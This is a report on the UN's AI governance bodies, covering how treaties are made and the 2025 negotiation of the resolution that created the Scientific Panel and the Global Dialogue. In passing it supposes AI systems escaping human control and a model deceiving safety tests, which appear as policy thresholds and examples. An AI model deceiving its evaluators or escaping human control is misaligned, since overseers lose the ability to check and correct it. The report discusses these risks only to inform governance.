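# The UN's AI bodies and the making of an international AI agreement

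## How a UN body can lead to a treaty

The United Nations (UN), an organisation of 193 states, has created three bodies since 2023 to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). The High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) was a group of experts that reported to the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, in September 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 experts who assess the research each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss how to govern AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), an older organisation linked to the UN, also runs AI summits and writes technical standards.

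None of these bodies has the authority to negotiate a treaty. Whether their work could still lead to an international AI agreement depends on how states make treaties at the UN and who must consent at each step.

In this report, an AI agreement is any written commitment on AI between states, binding or not. A treaty is a binding agreement. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title, so a protocol or a covenant can be a treaty. The Global Digital Compact, a text on digital policy that UN members adopted in September 2024, is not a treaty.

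### From a mandate to a binding treaty

A treaty usually starts with a negotiating mandate, a decision by states that authorises a named body to draft an agreement. At the UN, this is normally a resolution of the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. For the tax treaty now being negotiated, the General Assembly's *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations* (2024) set up a negotiating committee open to all members. The committee has a chair, 18 vice-chairs, a rapporteur and two supporting secretariats. It must draft a framework convention, which is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves detail to later protocols, along with the first two of those protocols. It must hold at least three sessions a year from 2025 to 2027, each lasting up to ten working days, and submit the final texts to the Assembly in the first quarter of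 the session that opens in September 2027.

Getting that mandate took two years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks, traces the process in its *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025) to December 2022, when Nigeria proposed a resolution for the African Group that committed states only to begin discussions. A report by the Secretary-General followed in September 2023. Another committee then spent much of 2024 on the terms of reference alone.

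Once a committee has a draft, states adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind them. Under the Vienna Convention, every state that took part in drawing up the text must by default consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

Signature comes next. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs in the ordinary way takes on no positive duties under the treaty. It signals that it intends to move toward ratification, and in the meantime it must not act so as to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, which its government does by depositing a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary. For treaties made at the UN, this is normally the Secretary-General, who held more than 550 of them at the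 time of the handbook. A vote in the national parliament does not replace the deposit. There is generally no time limit for ratifying, so a signatory can wait for decades. A state that never signed can usually join later through accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

Even then, the treaty enters into force only after meeting the conditions in its own text, typically a minimum number of ratifications. It then binds only the states that have consented to it. If 150 countries ratified an AI treaty and the United States did not, the United States would have no obligations under it.

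### What a resolution can do, and how states pass one

Under the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the General Assembly may discuss almost any matter and make recommendations to states. Its resolutions differ from treaties, which bind the states that join them. The Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, starts its *Resolutions of the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1987) from the premise that the Charter gives the Assembly no power to enact rules binding on states in their dealings with each other. The Assembly has firmer powers inside the organisation, where it approves the UN budget, divides the cost among the members and creates whatever subsidiary organs it needs. It can therefore found a scientific panel or a negotiating committee by resolution, with immediate effect, but it cannot require any state to have an AI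 model tested.

A recommendation can still help create law. As the Institut de Droit International concluded, a resolution may lay the basis for a treaty by indicating its subject matter and underlying policies, though states remain free to depart from both when they draft. A resolution may also serve as evidence of customary law, the rules that bind states because states follow them believing that the law requires it. That evidence is stronger when support is broad, and weaker when many states vote against the resolution or when the opposition is small but "qualitatively significant". On AI, a vote against by the United States or China would presumably be qualitatively significant.

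Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. "Important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security and all budgetary matters, need a two-thirds majority. Everything else needs a simple majority. The Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* count only votes for and against, so abstentions are ignored. Suppose 60 states vote for a resolution, 40 vote against and 93 abstain. The resolution has 60% of the counted votes, so it passes if it needs a simple majority, even though fewer than a third of the members supported it, but fails if it needs two thirds. A resolution to open talks on civilian AI would probably need only a simple majority, but the budget that funds the talks would need a two-thirds majority.

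In practice, the General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. This means they pass without a vote because no state formally objects. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a government may dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record and still let it through. But a single state can prevent consensus by asking for a vote, even if the other 192 agree.

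Deciding by consensus gives every delegation something close to a veto, and the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure, describes how delegations use it to extract concessions. Powerful governments also like consensus because in a vote they have no more weight than the smallest member. The argument for consensus is that states are more likely to carry out a recommendation they helped to write, but reaching it can take longer and weaken the text. When a vote remains possible, a state that holds out too long risks losing both the vote and the concessions it had already won, and that risk pushes both sides towards a deal.

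The tax committee disagreed over how to make decisions at its opening session in February 2025. France, speaking also for four other European countries, proposed that the committee decide by consensus. Ghana objected that this would stall the work and keep developing countries marginalized. The proposal lost by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions. Accounts of the rule adopted instead differ slightly, though under either version no single state can block the text. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin opens its report by describing a two-thirds majority where consensus fails. The ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, says the committee can settle the content of the convention by simple majority. Canada complained after the decision that a simple majority was too low a threshold, which fits the ICTD's account better.

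Singapore had warned during the debate that rules passed by a simple majority would not be widely adopted. The objection is hard to answer, because a state that is outvoted on the wording in committee can still refuse to ratify the treaty.

### Agencies and secretariats

The General Assembly does not control the UN's specialised agencies, such as the ITU and UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture). These are autonomous organisations that states created by separate agreements and then linked to the UN. The United Nations' *UN Family of Organizations* notes that they have their own governing bodies, budgets and secretariats. The Assembly can encourage the ITU to act on AI, but only the ITU's member states can instruct it to.

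A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves an organisation or a set of talks. It books the sessions, circulates documents, prepares background papers and keeps the record. The United Nations Charter bars UN staff from taking instructions from any government. This makes a secretariat acceptable as an organiser to states that distrust each other, but it also means the staff cannot commit any government to anything.

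### What a body can contribute, and how to judge it

A single UN body rarely handles every stage of a treaty. A body with no power to negotiate can still help by starting the negotiation, supplying evidence, hosting and running the talks, or drafting the text.

States must decide to start a negotiation. Only member states and the General Assembly's president can formally submit a draft resolution, so a group of experts cannot open talks by itself. It can recommend them, and some Assembly resolutions grow out of reports by the Secretary-General or subsidiary bodies. Experts can also help by assessing the evidence. Delegates will find it hard to agree on a rule if they disagree about how dangerous a technology is or what an inspector could measure. A shared assessment can narrow these disagreements, but not the delegates' conflicts of interest.

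Hosting carries some influence because whoever runs the talks sets the calendar and often proposes the compromise. The tax committee's chair, for example, drafted the voting rule that the committee accepted. Drafting is the role that most clearly needs a mandate. Experts and officials can suggest language, but the text becomes an agreement between states only when the states' delegates have negotiated and accepted it.

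Five tests help show how far a UN process can go: its mandate, the participation of the states that matter, its decision rule, its speed and its technical expertise.

The tax talks do well on mandate, since the committee has a defined task and a deadline. They did badly on participation from the first day, when the United States announced that it would withdraw and oppose the outcome, and its delegates walked out. The decision rule protects the talks from a veto, but it has the drawback that Singapore pointed out. If the committee meets its deadline, the final text will come five years after the first resolution, and ratification will follow. This is not unusually slow. The Associated Press' *Key UN committee adopts resolution paving the way for a first-ever treaty* describes a timetable for a convention on crimes against humanity with preparatory sessions in 2026 and 2027 and negotiating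 sessions in 2028 and 2029.

AI differs most from older subjects on the test of expertise. Finance ministries have tax specialists, so Singapore could suggest that these specialists form technical committees. But few governments employ people who have built or closely examined frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### What an AI agreement might regulate

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, set out one possible package in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It includes a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers must disclose information. Other parts would deal with authentic content and elections, access to computing power and data for poorer countries, standards for governments' own use of AI, and ways to make national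 rules fit together. Some of this could become a treaty, and some would work as guidelines. Military AI would need another forum, because the mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue exclude it.

Many countries could carry out some parts of that package, such as training officials or pooling datasets, without the leading AI powers. Rules on frontier models depend on those powers because so few places build the models. According to ITU figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centres. Because companies do not become parties to a treaty between states, a duty to test a model reaches the developer only if a government with authority over that developer accepts the duty and writes it into domestic law. If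 neither the United States nor China ratified a treaty on frontier AI, most frontier AI would fall outside it.

Countries without data centres also have a claim to be heard, since they will live with the effects of AI. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that take part in none of the existing international initiatives on AI governance. The UN can offer them a forum open to every state, which is its main advantage over a club of rich countries.

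### The UN's AI bodies by date

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI presents its findings to the Global Dialogue, whose co-chairs pass the results on to a review of the Global Digital Compact. States could decide at that review to go further. The ITU is involved throughout. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* lists it in the Dialogue's joint secretariat, with UNESCO, the UN's digital office and the Secretary-General's own office.

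- **2023 to September 2024:** The Secretary-General convenes the Advisory Body, whose final report recommends a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.
- **22 September 2024:** UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact and commit themselves to creating both.
- **26 August 2025:** The UN General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
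- **12 February 2026:** The Panel's 40 members begin a term that Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, dates to 11 February 2029.
- **July 2026:** The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva, next to the ITU's AI for Good summit, and the Panel presents its first report there.
- **2027:** The second Dialogue is due in New York. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.
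- **From September 2027:** The Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, with those consultations as one input, and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

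## The High-Level Advisory Body and its 2024 report

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up the Advisory Body in October 2023. He did not need a General Assembly vote because the body would only give advice. He chose the members from people nominated by governments and the public. Donors paid for a small secretariat.

The Body's terms of reference required two reports, and it gave both the same title. The interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), had to set out options for governing AI internationally. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), could include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international AI agency. An agency was therefore a possibility before the experts first met, but the Body also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect the prerogatives of governments and industry, which left less room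 for one.

### Members and consultations

The Body had 39 members from 33 countries, selected from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists a minister from the United Arab Emirates, a computer scientist who sat in the Saudi parliament and the director of an AI centre at a Moscow university. Reuters' *United Nations creates 39-member advisory body to address AI governance* lists three more company executives: Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

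The Advisory Body included senior staff of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Few UN committees have had as much first-hand knowledge of frontier AI, but these members also helped to write proposals that would affect their employers. All members served in a personal capacity, and the final report represents a "majority consensus", so no member had to endorse every point.

The Body wrote its interim report in under two months and then spent about five months consulting. It held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts on subjects such as children, open-source models and military AI. Over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written comments. Members also briefed governments repeatedly, and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. The Body drafted the final report in less than three months. A committee of states would have struggled to work that fast, because it would have had to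 negotiate the text between governments, whereas the Body did not have to negotiate its text with anyone outside it.

### Who is left out, and what experts feared

To show which countries were missing from AI diplomacy, the Body counted the states that had joined each of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Two were sets of AI principles, from the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the G20. Two were ministerial statements, from the Global Partnership on AI and the G7. The other three were the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. Seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives and 118 belonged to none. Camelli and de Mooij still used a figure of 118 in 2026, which matches this count.

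The 118 include 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one is in Eastern Europe, and none belongs to the UN's Western group, which includes Canada and Australia.

The seven countries that joined every initiative in the sample are the members of the G7. Since the sample includes a G7 statement, no other country could have joined them all. The count of 118 countries that joined none is more reliable, but it depends on what the Body left out. The Body excluded regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and it did not credit countries for belonging to the European Union or the African Union. Joining may also mean little. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul declaration six months later.

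The second piece of evidence was a survey of 348 experts from 68 countries, which the Secretary-General's technology office ran between 13 and 25 May 2024. The office invited people from its own and the Body's networks, then used referrals to find more in regions often left out of such discussions. Half of the respondents were nationals of countries in the Western group, and 127 reported expertise in training or developing AI.

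Respondents rated how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. They then rated 14 kinds of harm, including these:

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
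| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | Under 50% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | Under 50% |

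Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms. Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned than Western ones about 12 of them. Some of the widest gaps were over inaccurate information from AI in critical fields and unintended autonomous actions. These differences were one reason the Body wanted every region represented when experts assess risk, since a narrower group could miss others' concerns.

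The respondents were not a random sample of AI experts, so the percentages may not represent the field. The survey also asked about the 18 months to November 2025, so an expert who feared losing control of AI systems in 2030 could truthfully report little concern. The low score for loss of control is therefore weak evidence about the longer term, which an agency or a treaty would have to cover.

### The seven recommendations and their fate

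The Body released its final report on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Three days later, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create two of the seven things the Body had recommended.

The Body proposed a scientific panel of 30 to 50 unpaid experts, who would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. One precedent was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments inform the UN climate talks. States adopted the recommendation largely as it stood, and Minkara calls the Scientific Panel the "direct product" of the Body's proposal. The main change was that the General Assembly voted on the Panel's members, whereas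 the Body had in mind that the Secretary-General would choose them, as had happened with its own members.

The report proposed a policy dialogue in which governments would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, with companies and campaign groups joining for part of each session. Governments would compare their rules, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed national authorities. States adopted the idea as the Global Dialogue, but made it yearly.

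The Body proposed a standards exchange, a forum that would keep a register of definitions and AI standards, debate their quality and find the gaps. It had counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organisations by June 2024, up from three in 2018, and found that these organisations had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". In the Global Digital Compact, states only called on standards organisations to cooperate. Outside the Assembly, the ITU and two partner organisations took up part of the idea and held a summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025.

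The proposed **capacity development network** would have linked training centres around the world to give officials and researchers in poorer countries access to teaching, data and computing power. In the Compact, states encouraged partnerships for the same purposes but did not set up the network.

The Body proposed a global fund for AI and estimated that it would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions such as computing time. Even $1 billion would be less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. In the Compact, states asked the Secretary-General only for options for voluntary financing. The fund was still a proposal in July 2026, when the Scientific Panel discussed it in its first report.

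McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that a fund of this kind could deepen the dependence it is supposed to relieve. If technology companies donate the chips, models and training, the countries that benefit will still rely on those companies. The Body had partly foreseen this problem and wanted an independent board with members from governments, business, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. Such a board can decide who receives the donated computing power, but it cannot give a country control over the hardware and models.

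The Body wanted a global AI data framework that would set common definitions and principles for the data developers use to train AI, and provide model contracts for sharing that data. It did not think the framework needed to be binding. States instead asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group to discuss data governance in general.

The report proposed **an AI office in the UN Secretariat**, whose small staff would report to the Secretary-General, support the other six proposals and help the UN "speak with one voice" on AI. States did not take up this proposal, but the UN's digital office has taken on some of the work, including helping to run the Global Dialogue.

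Two of the Body's recommendations led to new institutions, one to give governments expert advice and the other for governments to discuss AI with each other. States agreed to weaker measures than the Body had recommended on funding and common data rules.

### Why the Body did not recommend an agency

The Body had sounded bolder in its interim report, where it wrote that self-regulation by companies was not enough and that states would have to enforce binding norms. At the global level, it said only that it could not rule out a need for binding rules and enforcement. It also estimated how long each function of an international system would take to build. Regular scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months. A process to assess the need for treaties and other frameworks, and to negotiate them, would take 24 to 36 months. Enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity that included "off-switches"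 would take longer.

The UN has moved more slowly. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel 20 months after the interim report, and the Panel presented its first findings 11 months after that. The 36 months for the negotiating function end in December 2026, and no UN body has a mandate to negotiate a general AI treaty.

In the final report, the Body stated that it was not recommending an agency "currently". Its consultations had convinced it that nobody had yet made the case for an organisation with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It had also found little interest among governments in an expensive new institution, and it wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year. Some commenters on the interim report added that states would first have to accept treaty obligations, because inspectors would otherwise have no rules to check compliance with.

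Others had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body's answer, that an agency must wait for a treaty, is reasonable up to a point but close to circular, because the Advisory Body did not ask states to start negotiating one.

It did describe what would change its mind. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with real powers. The Body named three possible thresholds for starting a formal process:

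- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024.

The Body warned that waiting for such a threat to appear could mean acting too late, and it suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question. However, it attached no measurements to the thresholds and named no one to judge when AI had crossed one, so governments have no agreed way to tell whether the systems of 2026 have done so. The difficulty also appears in the survey, where loss of control, the subject of the first threshold, was among the harms that worried respondents least.

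The Body also said that an agency could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they will not build weapons. The Body thought this comparison had limits. Nuclear programmes depend on specific materials, and states control much of the supply. AI has a huge range of uses, companies hold much of the capability, and military versions may be inexpensive and hard to spot.

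It also looked at arrangements that work without a treaty, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force has governments review each other's compliance and relies on damage to the reputations of those that fall short.

### Binding rules and red lines

A red line is a use or type of AI that states agree to prohibit outright. In its interim report, the Body asked what should trigger one and who would police it, and raised the ban on human cloning as a possible parallel. It did not settle the question for civilian AI. In the final report, it wrote that a red line "may one day be needed" in AI research, and that enforcing one would take worldwide support, monitoring and perhaps a new global mechanism. It suggested that the policy dialogue could debate two candidates: a ban on developing uncontrollable systems, and a requirement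 that people can trace the consequences of any AI system to someone legally responsible.

The Body was much firmer on weapons. It called clear red lines essential, including one against relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. It urged states to act on the Secretary-General's call to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. This was the only new AI treaty it plainly supported, and military AI is outside the mandates of the two institutions that resulted from its report.

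The Body supported binding rules in a few other places. It judged that companies' voluntary promises to label or remove deepfakes would not be enough without binding commitments, and it wanted binding norms for those who develop and use AI. It also surveyed existing law and found 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI. Of these, 23 were binding, but none of them was specifically about AI. Another 29 documents did deal with AI, but all were non-binding.

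### Criticism and influence

Much of the criticism in 2024 concerned the interim report, so the Body had time to respond. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, read it as both an analysis of the problem and an attempt to claim a role for the UN. The Body had already conceded that the UN should not be the sole arbiter of AI governance. In the final report, the Body tried to distinguish tasks the UN could lead from those where it should coordinate others or step aside.

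Other critics wanted more detail on data and complained that companies' secrecy about training data threatened people's rights and concentrated economic power. The Body responded with its data framework. Critics also pressed it to back its talk of inclusion with action, which it partly did by proposing the fund and the training network. These are among the recommendations that fared worst with governments. McNeil makes a related complaint, that the interim report's warnings about the power of a few companies largely disappeared from the Global Digital Compact.

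States adopted the compact three days after the final report was published, so the report can hardly have shaped its wording. If the Body influenced the text, it did so earlier, through its interim report and its briefings to governments during the negotiations.

Of the four roles that a UN body can play on the way to a treaty, the Advisory Body came closest to that of initiator. It started two institutions but never proposed a negotiating mandate for a general AI treaty. It informed governments with a useful count of who was missing from AI diplomacy and a limited survey of expert opinion. It hosted consultations, but no negotiations between states. It drafted no treaty text, though negotiators could reuse its thresholds and its list of functions for an agency.

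## How the General Assembly set the two mandates in 2025

When UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, they agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They left most of the details for later, including who would choose the panel's experts, how much say governments would have over the experts' work, and what the dialogue should produce.

In November 2024 Philémon Yang, then president of the General Assembly, asked the Spanish and Costa Rican ambassadors to the UN to run the talks, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). As co-facilitators, Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica chaired the meetings, wrote the drafts and looked for wording that no state would block.

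### Eight months of drafts

The official calendar, the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, begins with a consultation on 17 January 2025. The co-facilitators issued an elements paper, a summary of ideas without legal wording, on 28 February and the first full text, called the zero draft, on 19 March. Delegations went through the zero draft five times and the first revision three times. The co-facilitators issued three more revisions by mid-July.

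Blocs had an advantage in these meetings. For the March consultation, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) let groups of states speak first and gave each group five minutes, compared with three for a single country. The largest bloc was the Group of 77, which represents 134 developing countries and often speaks jointly with China. Kenya negotiated for the group throughout.

People outside government had far less access. Rahimi-Midani (2025) complains in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that the organisers invited them only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time.

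The drafts changed most on who would choose the experts and how governments would deal with them afterwards:

| Text | Who chooses the experts | Governments' contact with the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | Through the Dialogue |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Through the Dialogue |
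| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General, appoints 40 experts | A new "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the Assembly appoints them | One discussion a year in the Assembly |
| Third revision, 24 June | As in the second revision, with at most two experts per nationality | Up to two discussions a year |
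| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before, but with at most two per employer or institution instead of per nationality | Up to two discussions a year |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As before, with both limits | Up to two discussions a year |

On 17 July the co-facilitators called the fourth revision the "final draft" and put it under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. The deadline was 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). At least one delegation probably objected, because a fifth revision, with a file name dated 1 August, is attached to the *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (United Nations, 2025). Yang submitted the final text in his own name, so no state had to sponsor it, and the Assembly adopted it on 26 August as Resolution 79/325.

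### The Panel's distance from governments

Developing countries wanted governments to have a formal place in the Panel. In February the Group of 77 (2025) proposed a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states, and independent scientists in working groups. In March it repeated the proposal and "strongly" rejected the elements paper's selection committee. It argued that the Panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and that states should therefore have a defined role.

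China had pressed a similar view during the talks on the Global Digital Compact, when it worked with the Group of 77 to promote state-centred governance and strict sovereignty, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). Iran took a harder line on the Panel and declared that the choice of experts must stay "firmly under the authority of Member States", as Rahimi-Midani reports.

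The first revision came closest to what the Group wanted. It proposed a Plenary on AI, which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes as a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. States would have used the plenary to discuss the Panel's work, give the experts input and elect half of the committee that would appoint them. Three weeks later the co-facilitators removed the plenary and the committee. In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote that the new draft combined states' edits with their own "bridging proposals" where delegations disagreed.

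Tony Oweke represented the Group of 77 in AI negotiations at the UN and is now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In June 2026 he gave a participant's account of the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and that richer states "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

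Oweke knows the talks first-hand, but he negotiated for one side, and his word "tenuous" understates what that side first asked for. It wanted a plenary of governments with an elected bureau, which would have been the top layer of the institution. The Group may have scaled back its demand by the summer, in which case Oweke is describing its final position.

Both sides could point to the IPCC. Governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, so they find it harder to dismiss the results. But an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. An AI report that took that long would describe systems that almost nobody still used. Richer states also feared interference, and the European Union told the Assembly in August that it had consistently put the Panel's scientific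 independence first.

In April 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a possible compromise in which a council of 40 elected states would approve the yearly report. Any member could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. Governments would have had some influence over the report, and no single government could have blocked it. But a two-thirds majority could still have rewritten a scientific finding, which richer states wanted to rule out.

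Under the adopted text, the Panel's co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". Governments can criticise the Panel's work there but do not approve its reports, which gave the richer states most of what they wanted on this point.

### Rules that the resolution leaves out

States could not agree on how the Panel should operate, so they left most of that out of Resolution 79/325. Oweke says governments adopted a "vague resolution out of political expediency". In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure on matters such as conflicts of interest, the review of drafts and how experts make decisions. Resolution 79/325 contains no such rules and assigns no one to write them, so the task falls by default to the Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs.

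The experts must therefore decide for themselves how to settle disagreements, a freedom that few UN bodies have. If the 40 experts disagree about how likely an AI system is to escape human control, the resolution does not specify whether they should vote, publish both views or leave the question out. A government that dislikes the answer can then also attack the procedure, since it never agreed to one.

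States agreed more easily on limiting technology companies' influence. In the second revision, they only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. From the third revision, they required disclosure, and members must keep their disclosures up to date after appointment.

Governments were also wary of the UN's own agencies. According to Oweke, these agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, and lobby governments for wording that favours them. The zero draft named the UN's digital office, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff support. The adopted text refers instead to a working group that spans many UN agencies, and provides no new money.

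### Nominations and geographic balance

The adopted text divides the choice of experts between the Secretary-General and states. The Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications from anyone and recommends 40 people. The General Assembly then appoints them. The list has one name for each seat, so states can accept or reject it but have no other candidates to choose from.

States can also nominate candidates, and the treatment of those nominations changed late in the talks. The second and third revisions required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from governments and from others. In the fourth, the co-facilitators removed that requirement and asked for candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. The UN General Assembly kept the new language in August but restored due consideration for governments' nominations only. The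 call is still officially open to everyone, but the Secretary-General doesn't have to give a university's candidate the same consideration as a government's.

The reversal suits the Group of 77, which listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities on the day of adoption. Civil society groups had pushed in the opposite direction. In June, Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, argued in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that selection was already too centred on states. The same article reports that the Group of 77 and China, the largest bloc in the negotiations, could not support the co-facilitators' second revision, partly because they wanted member states to have primacy.

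Geographic balance had wide support, so the argument was about how strictly to define it. The zero draft would have given each of the five UN regional groups eight of the 40 advisory seats, so Africa, with 54 states, would have had as many as Eastern Europe, with 23. The co-facilitators later dropped the fixed quota. In the third revision, they wrote "balanced geographic representation" into the sentence that creates the Panel and capped each nationality at two members.

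Under the cap, Americans and Chinese nationals can each hold at most 5% of the seats, although companies from those two countries build most frontier AI. Rahimi-Midani warns that the limits could exclude outstanding researchers, including some with dual nationality or several employers. Losing them would weaken a body that needs people who understand the most advanced systems. But if a third of the members came from American companies and universities, many governments would have an excuse to ignore the report.

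### "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"

Under the resolution, the Panel is to produce one yearly summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus shorter thematic briefs when the experts think they are needed. The Group of 77 had asked for "policy-relevant" assessments in February, and the term was in the first revision. "Non-prescriptive" first appeared in the second revision, when the co-facilitators also removed the plenary, a standing body through which governments could have influenced the Panel. The drafts do not show who proposed "non-prescriptive", but the timing suggests a trade, since governments without a plenary had more reason to stop the experts from telling them what to do.

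The Panel can report that a type of safety test fails to detect deception by a model, and it can compare the likely effects of several rules, but it cannot recommend that states adopt one of them or start negotiating a treaty. The Advisory Body was free to make such recommendations, and made seven. Speakers at a meeting of diplomats in February 2026 treated the restriction as a strength. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they repeatedly stressed that the Panel's value lay in clarifying risks, opportunities and trade-offs.

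States narrowed the Panel's scientific task in other ways too. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) would have had the experts scan for future developments, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start research on what poorer countries lacked. The Group of 77 wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies. Business lobbies opposed this. ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, wanted a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research, and CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, proposed adding that the Panel should build "on existing research".

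The adopted text limits the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", which is close to what the companies had asked for. This limit matters for frontier AI because developers hold much of the evidence and publish only part of it. The resolution gives the Panel no right to see a company's unpublished test results.

### The exclusion of military AI

The elements paper and the zero draft did not mention military AI. The exclusion grew over three revisions:

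- **4 June:** the UN General Assembly draft described the Global Digital Compact as dealing with "the non-military domain".
- **24 June:** the next UN General Assembly draft stated that the resolution itself did not touch the development or use of AI for military purposes.
- **17 July:** the fourth UN General Assembly draft extended the limit to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and this wording survived.

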